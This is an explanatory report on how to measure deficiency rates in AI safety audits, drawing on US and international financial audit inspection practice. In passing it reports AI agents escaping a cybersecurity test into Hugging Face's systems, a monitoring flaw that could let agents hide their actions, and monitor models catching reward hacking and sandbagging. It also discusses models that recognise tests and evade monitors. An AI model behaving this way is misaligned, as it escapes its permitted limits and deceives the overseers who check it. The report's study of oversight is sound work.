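# Reporting rates of material deficiencies in AI safety evaluations and audits

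## Audits, reviews of audits, and the deficiency rate

A deficiency rate is the share of re-examined audits in which an overseer found a serious fault. The longest published record of such rates comes from financial auditing, where a US regulator inspects a selection of company audits and reports how many lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. A similar rate for AI would measure how often outside evaluators lacked enough evidence when they confirmed a developer's safety claims.

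People who work on AI use the following terms loosely. In this section, an evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, with a stated method and a result. An audit is an independent examination of a developer's systems, practices or claims against stated criteria, and it ends in a conclusion. A review is an overseer's re-examination of a finished audit or evaluation, usually called an inspection when a regulator does it. A material deficiency is a fault in an audit or evaluation serious enough to leave its conclusion without sufficient support.

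*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms a little differently. It uses "evaluation" for anything that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming a particular claim. Audits, as it describes them, involve both. Under either usage, an audit ends in a conclusion that somebody else will rely on, and the deficiency rate concerns how well the evidence supports that conclusion.

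### Three layers, and how each can fail alone

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months. The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong testing does not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

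Apollo's audit examines the developer's claims about a model and its safeguards. In a hypothetical review of that audit, someone would later check whether the evidence in Apollo's file was good enough to support Apollo's conclusions.

Suppose OpenAI's models tried to get around their controls during internal use, and Apollo found and reported the attempts. The fault would be in the models, not the audit. Now suppose the models never tried this, and the auditors correctly concluded so after reading logs from two quiet weeks. The audit would still be deficient, because two quiet weeks can't support a conclusion about internal use in general. A reviewer of an audit can also make mistakes, which are faults in the review and don't change the quality of the model or the audit. For example, the reviewer may miss the sampling problem here because the report reads well and they never ask how the auditors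 chose the weeks. Another reviewer may fault a good audit because they misunderstand its sampling method.

The two quiet weeks are a hypothetical example, but similar limits exist in practice. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. An audit under those terms can still be sound if it draws conclusions only about what they cover.

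Public discussion tends to confuse flaws in AI developers' safeguards with flaws in the audits of those safeguards. In a pilot in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. These were flaws in OpenAI's safeguards, and finding them reflects well, if anything, on the evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also assesses developers, and no company ranked above a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The index does not grade audits, so its grades cannot be converted into a deficiency rate.

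A single event can reveal both a fault in how a test was run and something about the model being tested. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside partners had run cybersecurity evaluations in which model activity spread beyond the intended boundaries. The company attributed this to the partners' test configurations and controls in combination with the models' growing capabilities. The fault in the tests was not necessarily a material deficiency, because a badly contained test may still measure a capability well enough to support its result.

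METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and about 1,300 transcripts to read, some millions of tokens long. They gave much of the reading to AI agents. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, list the investigators' warnings about their own findings, including that these agents may have made errors nobody caught and that the investigators had no protection against agents that deceived them.

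The investigators' admission that their tools were weak does not make the work deficient if its conclusions are modest enough for the evidence. By listing the weaknesses, they have at least told readers how cautious to be. To judge whether the work is deficient, a reviewer would have to read a sample of the transcripts and check whether they support the findings.

To do that, a reviewer needs the audit file, and getting it may be the largest practical obstacle for AI audits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the point or Apollo establishes it independently. In the METR and Redwood pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received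 a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Redaction terms vary, however. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the AI agents that four developers use internally, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. That helps, but people who have only the published reports will still often be unable to tell whether evidence was missing or the developer withheld it. Brundage and colleagues hold that another auditor with the unredacted report and the same access should be able to reproduce the key steps and reach similar conclusions, which is probably the standard audits need.

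A different result when a reviewer repeats a test proves little by itself. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system can produce different outputs from the same input depending on the model version, its settings or chance. A reviewer therefore has to examine the original test's design as well as its result. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* explains that reviewers can judge whether the data and metrics suited the test's purpose only if the evaluator made that purpose clear.

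### The formula and the five choices behind it

The arithmetic is short:

deficiency rate = d / n

n is the number of audits the overseer reviewed, and d is the number of those with at least one material deficiency. An audit adds one to d whether it has one material deficiency or six.

Two overseers could look at the same industry in the same year and publish quite different deficiency rates without either making a mistake. The formula doesn't specify the population, the selection, the unit counted, the severity threshold or the reviewer, so each overseer has to choose them.

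The population is the set of audits or evaluations that the rate describes, and for AI it is unclear what belongs in it. Goodfire, another of the four organisations working with OpenAI, will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that this work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. A strict overseer would probably exclude it as technical help rather than an audit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method, or supply missing expertise. Only those that test a claim and reach a conclusion on it clearly fit the definition of an audit.

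The research literature has the same problem. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) surveys work on system integration audits in AI. Over 66% of the "audits" in that work are concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents specify no explicit auditor role. An overseer who used every document with "audit" in its title as the population would therefore count many audits that were never carried out.

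An overseer can select audits for review at random, with known probabilities, or based on risk. Risk-based selection targets the audits that the overseer thinks are most likely to be deficient, or would be most harmful if they were. This can be better for finding deficiencies, but the resulting rate describes the selected audits and cannot simply be applied to all audits.

The deficiency rate depends on the unit counted. Apollo's work at OpenAI is one engagement that will lead to two reports on four claims. If a reviewer found too little evidence for exactly one of those claims, the rate would be one in one if the overseer counts engagements, one in four if it counts claims, and one in two if it counts reports and the claim appears in only one of them. METR's risk report raises the same problem in reverse, because one exercise covers four companies.

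A fault counts as a material deficiency when it exceeds the severity threshold. Any sensible threshold would exclude a mislabelled chart and include a conclusion with no evidence behind it, but most disputes are about cases in between. Reviewers of AI audits have little guidance on these cases. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work within the company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Without an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough, each overseer has to set its own threshold.

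Reviewers make mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of deficient audits that a reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of sound audits that a reviewer clears. Raising one usually lowers the other. Hall and Thompson found this when they had AI models check transcripts of other AI agents for misbehaviour, using human reviewers' labels as the standard. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of the innocent transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating on a benchmark task) and around 80% of the sandbagging (hiding one's true abilities). Trying to catch more of the real cases brought more false alarms. Those models were judging agents, not audits, so the percentages do not apply to audit reviews, but audit reviewers face the same kind of trade-off when they decide how suspicious to be.

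An overseer also has to set a tolerance, which is the highest deficiency rate that a programme accepts before it acts. The tolerance plays no part in measuring the rate.

### Why the question is live

Companies and governments have begun to rely on outside evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, calls on AI developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their controls work. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and California has passed laws on who may conduct evaluations. NAAIMES (2026), a document from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes third-party evaluators as "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

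Much less is settled about how to judge the quality of evaluators' work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who licenses the auditors and who pays them among the questions for the next Congress.

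Who pays for an audit can affect its quality. Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two bills on auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." If that caution softens a conclusion, someone reading only the finished report cannot tell, but a reviewer with access to the audit file might.

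No one seems to have published a deficiency rate for audits of frontier AI developers, meaning those that build the most capable general-purpose systems, by early December 2026. The nearest published count is probably in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, which found that most audits in its corpus lack an external, independent auditor. That is worrying, but it concerns who did the audits. To get a deficiency rate, someone would have to re-examine the audits and count how many reached unsupported conclusions.

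Transluce, another of OpenAI's four assessors, will examine whether the company's own safety evaluations after training are sufficient. This is closer to reviewing an audit, but Transluce will be checking a developer's tests rather than another auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues had already called in January 2026 for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public analysis of audit quality, and for an official "auditor of auditors" modeled on the one in financial auditing.

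### A fictional programme

There is no real programme to draw on, so the arithmetic here is based on an invented one. In it, an overseer is responsible for 200 AI audits a year and classes 40 as high-risk and the other 160 as ordinary. Every number in the table is fictional, and none is an estimate of how good AI audits are.

| Group (fictional) | Audits a year | Share with a material deficiency |
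|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 40 | 30% |
| Ordinary | 160 | 10% |
| All audits | 200 | 14% |

The 14% is the true rate, which the overseer would find if it reviewed all 200 audits and its reviewers made no mistakes. The overseer does not know this figure, the 30% or the 10%. It knows which group each audit is in, and has to estimate all three figures from the audits it chooses to review.

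## What makes a deficiency material

The fictional overseer has to decide which faults are serious enough to count as material before it can estimate how many of its 200 audits have a material deficiency. If it sets a lower severity threshold, it will get a higher rate from the same files. Overseers in finance and certification have had to write such thresholds down, and their wordings differ enough that the same fault can count as material in one system but not in another.

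### Definitions in use

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audits of companies that sell securities to the US public, and sorts the faults it finds into three parts of each inspection report. The PCAOB wording below comes from its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), on one of the four largest audit firms. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) has 56 member regulators and needs one definition that fits them all, which it gives in its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026). Certification bodies, by contrast, check whether an organisation's system for managing something, such as quality, meets a published standard. Their definitions come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, and IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 3* (2016) reproduces them.

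| Category | What puts a fault in it | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| US Part I.A | When it issued its report, the firm "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion(s)" | The auditor |
| US Part I.B | The firm broke another of the regulator's standards or rules, apart from those on independence | The auditor |
| US Part I.C | The firm appears to have broken the rules on independence from its clients | The auditor |
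| International finding on a figure or disclosure in the accounts | The firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion, or failed to identify or address a material (or likely material) accounting error | The auditor |
| International finding on any other theme | The firm departed from auditing standards or requirements | The auditor |
| Major nonconformity | The client fails a requirement in a way that "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results" | The audited organisation |
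| Minor nonconformity | The client fails a requirement without that effect | The audited organisation |

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding as the most widely used measure of a firm's performance.

Three of the 64 Deloitte audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 fell into Part I.A. In one, Deloitte tested no controls over the prices that a consumer goods company used to record revenue in some of its business units. It then checked too small a sample of revenue in one unit because it had set the sample size assuming that the controls worked. In another, Deloitte relied on its client's report on customer discounts without testing the report's accuracy, even though it had identified revenue as a fraud risk. In the third, the only deficiency was that Deloitte tested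 no controls over the accuracy of the contract dates that partly determined when the client recorded certain revenue.

The parts of a US inspection report sort faults mainly by type and only loosely by severity. Part I.B lists faults of a different kind from those in Part I.A, and some of them sound worse. In one of 61 audits, Deloitte did not ask the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) about fraud risks. In two others, its audit report left out a required statement that the accounts include their notes. Neither fault adds to the Part I.A rate, although most people would probably find the missing fraud question more worrying than the missing statement.

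The same goes for Part I.C. The inspectors found ten instances, across eight companies, in which the audit committee had not approved services in advance as the independence rules require. They caution that such an entry does not necessarily mean the firm lacked objectivity. A similar case in AI would be an evaluator that sold consulting work to the developer it was auditing. An overseer could reasonably treat that as very serious and still leave it out of the deficiency rate, because a conflict of interest doesn't by itself show that the auditor's evidence was insufficient.

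IFIAR's definition of a finding is broader than the PCAOB's threshold for Part I.A. A lapse in communication with an audit committee is a departure from auditing standards, so it can count as an IFIAR finding even if the evidence for the opinion was good. In the 2025 survey, regulators looked at this theme in 725 audits of listed companies, and 79 had at least one finding on it. The PCAOB put Deloitte's three lapses of this type in Part I.B, so IFIAR percentages and Part I.A percentages are based on different thresholds. IFIAR's threshold is also somewhat unclear, because its main text calls a finding a "significant deficiency", while its detailed definition for these other themes mentions only a departure from standards. IFIAR also warns that the survey does not assess how severe individual findings are.

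In certification, a certification body must verify that the client has corrected a major nonconformity before it grants the certificate, but for a minor one it only has to accept the client's plan to correct it. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can add up to a major one if they point to a systemic failure. Certification bodies can't set their own threshold for "major". One reserved the term for findings with a "crucial impact" on the system's objectives, which did not comply with the standard, according to a reply published by European Accreditation.

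### Deviations by the developer

A nonconformity is a fault in the organisation under audit, not in the audit itself, so a certifier who finds ten of them may have done an excellent audit. People are likely to confuse the two kinds of fault in AI as well, because a new law uses the word "material" for faults by developers.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act's section on safety frameworks and describe any "material deviations" from it.

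Suppose a developer's published framework commits it to reassess its safeguards before every major release, and it skips the reassessment for one release. That is a material deviation by the developer, whether or not the auditor reports it. If the auditor finds the gap in the release records and reports it, the audit is sound. If the auditor never checks those records and reports substantial compliance, the audit has a material deficiency. An audit would also be deficient if the auditor misread the records and reported a deviation by a developer that had in fact complied.

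Counting the material deviations in Illinois reports therefore provides information about developers' compliance but very little about the quality of the audits. The count could even rise because auditors have got better at finding deviations.

The Act's list of definitions does not include "material deviation", so two auditors may treat the same skipped reassessment differently. If an auditor recorded the lapse and gave reasons for treating it as minor, a reviewer might disagree with the judgement without finding any lack of evidence. The reviewer has a much stronger case for a deficiency if the auditor left the lapse out and gave no reasons.

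### The evidence test and the outcome test

There are two rival tests for whether a fault in an audit is material. Under the evidence test, a fault is material if the auditor's evidence did not support the conclusion when the auditor issued it. Under the outcome test, a fault is material if correcting it would change the conclusion.

Part I.A applies the evidence test. The PCAOB warns that when it lists such a deficiency, "it does not necessarily mean that the issuer’s financial statements are materially misstated", or that the company's financial controls have serious undisclosed weaknesses. Often the inspectors can't tell, because they have only what the auditor kept and what the company published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books. An audit can still appear in Part I.A even if the firm does the missing work after the date of issue.

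The warning has one exception, a class within Part I.A called "audits with an incorrect opinion", which comes close to the outcome test. An audit belongs there if a deficiency identified in connection with the inspection led the company to restate its accounts, or led the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on the company's controls. None of Deloitte's three Part I.A audits was in this class, but that doesn't show that the three opinions were right, since the inspectors often have no way of finding out. The class also excludes restatements unrelated to the inspection.

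IFIAR has not tried to count the misstatements behind its members' findings. Countries differ in how they correct errors in accounts, and many regulators have no mandate to decide whether accounts are misstated. Still, 35 of its members track whether findings lead to a material misstatement.

The best argument for the evidence test is that it doesn't reward luck. Suppose an auditor signs off 100 AI models as "low risk" without testing any of them, and 97 really are low risk. Three of these audits are deficient under the outcome test and all 100 under the evidence test, which is surely the better description of this auditor. The difference matters most when the dangers are rare and severe, because a careless auditor will then be right nearly all the time. The evidence test is also practical, since a reviewer can usually apply it from the audit file without repeating the audit.

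People who favour the outcome test can reply that readers of an audit mostly want to know whether its conclusion is right. The evidence test counts an audit with one untested control alongside one that missed a disaster. Audit committee members have already asked for clearer distinctions in the severity of inspection findings, according to Corporate Board Member's *Audit Committee Members Weigh In On PCAOB Strategic Priorities*. Staff materials that the PCAOB (2026) posted in August also cover inspection reporting, though the Board has not adopted them. If reviewers judge only what is in the file, auditors may concentrate on documentation. Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier AI auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and a badly run evidence test would encourage that.

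Certifiers have had a similar argument. In 2018 the Dutch accreditation body RvA, which oversees certifiers, examined a file in which a client's management review did not demonstrably cover some required topics, including whether its earlier actions on risks had worked. The certifier called this minor because the client's quality department was dealing with those topics anyway. It accepted a new template for the review and issued the certificate, planning to check at the next visit whether the client had used the template. European Accreditation's *Definition of nonconformity* records RvA's complaint that the certifier had followed the 2015 definitions exactly and still certified a client that had failed a requirement in the certifier's own audit. RvA wanted proof of the fix before certification, as it believed the 2011 edition of the standard had required. The published reply was that the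 answer depends on the nature and context of the fault, because intended results differ between organisations.

The certifier had applied something like an outcome test by asking whether the gap affected the client's results. RvA objected to that test. Its concern was that the client could not show it had met the requirement.

The outcome test becomes more like the evidence test if it counts faults that might change the conclusion, not only those that would. IFIAR's wording covers likely potential errors as well as actual ones, and under the certification standard a "significant doubt" about process control can be enough for a major nonconformity. Evidence is usually insufficient because better evidence might change the conclusion, so a loose outcome test can amount to an evidence test. The result can also depend on whether faults are corrected one at a time or together, because three small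 faults might jointly change a conclusion that none would change alone.

The evidence test is probably the better choice for a published deficiency rate, because reviewers can apply it to every file but will know the true outcome for only some. They can still label the audits whose conclusions turned out to be wrong, roughly as the PCAOB does with incorrect opinions.

### Hard cases in AI evaluation

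The examples here are hypothetical, and their numbers are invented.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it tools, better instructions and several attempts. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer networks, but allows it only one attempt at each task and no tools. The model solves 10% of the tasks, and the evaluator concludes that it lacks a dangerous capability. With ordinary tools and ten attempts, it would have solved 60%. This deficiency is material by both criteria, because the evidence supported only a claim about one attempt without tools, and better elicitation would have reversed the evaluator's conclusion about what the model can do.

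Now suppose better elicitation would have raised the score only to 15%, still well below the danger line. The deficiency is immaterial under the outcome test because the conclusion would not have changed, but material under the evidence test because the evaluator had no way of knowing that at the time. Similarly, Deloitte tested a smaller revenue sample than its opinion needed, though the accounts may have been fine anyway.

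Elicitation methods also improve. If an evaluator uses the best methods known in March and a researcher finds a much better one in September, the March conclusion may be wrong even though the evaluator made no mistake. That audit would still pass the evidence test if the evaluator had limited the conclusion to methods known in March. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar when they recommend that findings come with explicit assumptions and lapse once key assumptions no longer hold. There seems to be no agreed minimum for the tools, attempts or hours that elicitation requires, so careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same audit did enough.

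Leaked questions can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on what the evaluation measures. If the questions and answers were in the training data, the model may be repeating what it memorised. On an evaluation of dangerous knowledge, that inflates the score. A model that still scores low is probably no more capable than the evaluator concluded, so an evaluator who overlooked the leak and reported a low capability made a mistake, but it need not be material under either the evidence test or the outcome test. On an evaluation of whether a model refuses harmful requests, the same leak makes the model look safer than it is. A confident conclusion would then fail the evidence test, while the result of the outcome test would depend on how the model handled requests it had not seen.

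No one has settled how much checking an evaluator should do when the developer holds all the relevant data. Usually only the developer can search the training data for leaked test items. An evaluator who only takes the developer's word that the items weren't there is in much the same position as Deloitte with its client's discount report, and by that comparison the audit is deficient. However, Deloitte could have tested the report, and the evaluator may have no access to the training data. The evaluator could still write new items and compare the scores, or state plainly that the conclusion relies on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues accept more reliance on information from the company at their lower levels of assurance, provided that readers know which level they are getting.

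A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently because of them. The outcome test is then nearly unusable, because a reviewer would have to repeat the evaluation in a form the model could not distinguish from real use, and nobody may know how to build such an evaluation.

The evidence test still works, but the result depends heavily on how the evaluator worded the conclusion. If a model made no attempt to evade its monitors in 500 test scenarios, the evaluator can report exactly that. To conclude that the model won't try in ordinary use, the evaluator needs more evidence, such as logs of real use or checks for signs that the model recognised the tests. The Illinois General Assembly made a similar distinction when it defined critical safety incidents. A model's deception of its developer can be an incident only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit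 it, so such an evaluation can't directly observe the deception that could count as an incident.

Reviewers could reasonably treat every unqualified conclusion about a model's behaviour in use as deficient until evaluators can rule out that the model recognised it was being tested. That might make nearly every behavioural audit deficient, and the deficiency rate would no longer separate careful evaluators from careless ones. On a more lenient view, an evaluator who used the best available checks had sufficient evidence by the standards of the field, but the whole field could then pass while missing the same problems. This case has no settled answer either, and an overseer would need to publish which view it takes.

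The two tests differ most when records are missing. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model is low risk, and a second team later confirms it with a full set of tests, but the first evaluator's file has no transcripts and no record of the model's settings. The audit passes the outcome test because the conclusion was confirmed. The result under the evidence test depends on whether the evaluator ran the tests and lost the logs, or never ran them and so had no evidence when they reached the conclusion. The file would look the same in either case.

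According to the PCAOB's description of its 2026 inspections, inspectors interview financial audit teams as well as reading their work papers. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and may look at further documents. If they still suspect one, they invite a written response before they decide. An honest AI safety evaluator could use the same steps to show that the tests took place. If the evidence still can't be recovered, the reviewer needs a default. Counting the audit as deficient will be unfair to some honest evaluators, but clearing it would reward people for keeping no records.

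In Illinois, gaps in an auditor's records may result from the developer's restrictions. The Act allows developers to restrict auditors from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing materials, and to require them to read documents on the premises. An auditor could therefore do a thorough audit and have few records of it. The auditor's report must still describe the method and the nature of the information reviewed, and a reviewer could ask the developer for the original documents. Good records kept by the developer would help, and the law firm Cooley advises developers to review, before the first audits, how consistently they document evaluations and safety tests. Whether an overseer should excuse gaps caused by the developer's security rules remains an open question.

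Refused access is easier to judge if the auditor discloses it. Suppose a developer refuses an auditor's request for three months of internal monitoring logs, and the auditor reports the refusal and draws no conclusion about internal use. The audit passes the evidence test because its conclusion goes no further than the evidence. The outcome test is awkward to apply because no one can say whether the logs would have changed the overall picture, and a reviewer who counted that against the auditor would be penalizing them for the developer's decision. Under the Illinois Act, the refusal might itself be a material deviation, since the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the auditor checks compliance with the section that contains this requirement.

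Disclosing that evidence is missing doesn't always fix the deficiency. If the auditor mentions the missing logs on page 40 but states on page 1 that the developer's safeguards work during internal use, the evidence still doesn't adequately support the conclusion. It is difficult to judge how much evidence a developer can refuse to provide before the auditor should decline to give an overall conclusion, and there is no agreed threshold.

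## How financial audit regulators measure and publish the rate

An overseer with a severity threshold also needs a procedure for applying it to real files and a policy on what to publish. The PCAOB, which has inspected audits for more than 20 years, describes its procedure in enough detail for an outsider to follow an inspection from the choice of firm to the published report.

### One US inspection, step by step

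More than 1,600 accounting firms worldwide have registered with the PCAOB, according to a PCAOB investor bulletin (2025). The PCAOB annually inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 companies, and it inspects those that audit fewer at least once every three years. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms, only 14 of which were on the annual schedule, according to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Most of the firms counted in one year's rate are therefore not counted in the next year's.

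The inspectors then choose audits, partly by risk and partly at random, and the firm has no say. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), allows them to pick an audit that is the subject of a lawsuit.

PCAOB inspectors review only selected areas of an audit, usually those that are complex, are important to the accounts, or have caused trouble before, such as revenue. They also look at some more routine areas that they seldom check, and in 2024 they found a deficiency in 10% of those. The PCAOB warns that it does not aim to find every deficiency in an audit. An audit counts as sound in the deficiency rate if inspectors found nothing serious in the parts they read. Some of these audits would probably have failed if inspectors had read the rest, so the rate may understate how many of the reviewed audits had a material deficiency.

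Most inspections start within seven months of the audit report. By then the auditor must have assembled a complete and final file. The PCAOB has cut the deadline for this from 45 days after the report's release to 14, partly to leave less time for improper alterations. A similar deadline for AI evaluators would leave reviewers with fewer incomplete files.

If the inspectors still suspect a deficiency after talking to the audit team, they describe it in a comment form. After the firm has had a chance to reply, the PCAOB decides whether to include the matter in the inspection report and, if so, in which part.

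The firm gets another chance to object when it sees a draft of the report. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, the Board can revise the draft in response, and it must attach the firm's answer to the final version, with confidential material removed. A firm that still disagrees has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, to review the disputed assessment.

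These steps protect firms against false findings, but they don't correct missed deficiencies. If inspectors wrongly clear an audit, the firm has no reason to object, and nobody else knows enough to do so. The right of reply probably improves specificity (the share of sound audits that inspectors clear) without improving sensitivity (the share of deficient audits that they flag) much.

### What the public sees

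The published report names the audit firm but not its clients, which it calls Issuer A, Issuer B and so on. It gives each client's industry unless that would identify the company. Readers don't see the comment forms or the auditor's work papers. This anonymity would be hard to achieve for AI audits, because so few companies build frontier models that most readers could guess who "Developer A" was.

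The PCAOB also withholds Part II of the report at first. This part contains criticisms of the firm's quality control system, meaning its arrangements for training, supervising and checking its auditors. In 2024, for example, inspectors criticised systems that gave no reasonable assurance that partners would supervise audits properly. By law, these criticisms stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the Board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise, the Board can publish them.

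In 2024 the Board made this decision on 101 inspection reports. It found that the firm had satisfactorily addressed every criticism in about 66% of them and had failed to fix at least one in the other 34%. During the 12 months, firms sent in two draft responses on average and got staff feedback on each, so they could revise their responses before the Board decided.

The public therefore learns about quality control problems mainly at firms that failed to fix them, so the number of published criticisms does not show how common such problems are. Readers cannot work this out from the deficiency rate either, because the PCAOB warns them not to infer a Part II criticism from any number of Part I findings. The PCAOB also says that a report is not meant to be a "balanced report card or overall rating tool".

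### What the US rates count

Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that six of the 64 PwC audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 appeared in Part I.A, a rate of about 9%. This is a share of the reviewed audits, not of all the audits PwC carried out.

The all-firm rate is calculated the same way, with every reviewed audit of a public company in the denominator (just over 800 in 2024). The table uses figures from the PCAOB's staff update to show the share of reviewed audits at each class of firm that had a Part I.A deficiency. Network firms belong to global groups such as Deloitte or KPMG.

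| Class of firm | Inspection schedule | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | Mixed | 46% | 39% |
| Six US network firms | Yearly | 34% | 26% |
| Other firms with over 100 clients | Yearly | 53% | 52% |
| Network firms with 100 clients or fewer | Every three years | 35% | 26% |
| Other firms with 100 clients or fewer | Every three years | 67% | 61% |

Several of the 2024 figures are estimates. PCAOB staff published them in March 2025, before many of the inspection reports were final, so they counted audits whose comment forms they expected to lead to a Part I.A finding. If a firm later persuaded the PCAOB to drop a finding, the final rate would be slightly lower. The staff also corrected an error in their previous update, which had given the 2023 rate for the large non-network firms as 51% instead of 53%. This two-point correction is larger than the one-point improvement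 they reported for the same class in 2024. The class had also changed, with B F Borgers leaving and another firm joining.

The all-firm rate depends on how many audits the PCAOB reviews in each class of firm. In an invented example, it reviews 400 audits at large firms, where 20% are deficient, and 400 at small firms, where 60% are, so the overall rate is 40%. If it moved 100 of its reviews from small firms to large ones the next year, the rate would fall to 35%, though no firm had improved. Such a shift can't fully explain the real fall from 46% to 39%, because the rate fell in every class.

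Each audit also counts equally, however large the company. The four biggest firms audit about 80% of the US stock market by value, and their combined deficiency rate in 2024 was 20%, so the 39% rate is a poor measure of how much of investors' money depends on deficient audits. It better reflects the audit profession as a whole, including its many small firms.

The PCAOB published its 2025 reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that the PCAOB did not release a staff study with all-firm rates alongside them, as it had a year earlier. The 2024 all-firm rate therefore seems to be the latest available.

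The PCAOB also inspects audits of brokerages, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. In 2025 it found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it selected, down from more than 75% the year before, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The PCAOB selected 103 audits by 61 firms, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026), so about 68 had faults.

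Brokerage and company audits had nearly the same deficiency rate in 2024 when deficiencies of any kind were counted. The rate was 76% for brokerage audits, according to the training company MY-CPE, and about three-quarters for company audits, according to PCAOB staff. The 66% reported for brokerage audits is far above the 39% for company audits, but the brokerage figure seems to include deficiencies of any kind, while the 39% counts only those in Part I.A.

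Auditors of brokerages audit the accounts and also examine or review the brokerage's own report on whether it followed certain customer-protection rules. The PCAOB gives separate deficiency rates for these kinds of work, as Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Annual Report on Interim Inspections of Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026) shows, so anyone quoting a brokerage rate needs to say which work it covers.

Investors can't use the 66% to judge a particular auditor, because the PCAOB publishes only a yearly summary of its brokerage inspections and some supplementary data. It does issue individual firm reports for auditors of public companies. The brokerage programme is still officially interim, but the PCAOB's chair wants a permanent one by early 2027.

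### The international survey

The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its member regulators each year about their own inspections of firms in the six largest audit networks (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Grant Thornton, KPMG and PwC). Regulators from 52 jurisdictions took part in the 2025 survey, and 39 of them sent results on audits of listed companies and similar public-interest entities. They had inspected 836 of these audits and reported at least one finding in 292, a headline rate of 35%.

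The survey includes a finding only if the regulator raised it with the firm in a formal inspection report. IFIAR defines "finding" broadly, so some findings don't concern the evidence for the audit opinion. Audits with at least one finding had 3.3 on average.

The rate fell from 47% in 2014, when IFIAR began tracking it, to 26% by 2022. It then rose to 32% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. IFIAR prefers three-year averages because single years are noisy. Pooling its published counts gives 30% for 2022 to 2024 and 33% for 2023 to 2025, so the recent rise does not depend on one bad year.

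It's much less clear that audits have got worse. IFIAR says its survey does not measure changes in audit quality empirically. Regulators inspect a different mix of firms and audits each year, and most don't inspect every network firm annually. They also change their inspection programmes, though IFIAR says no such change has significantly affected the results so far.

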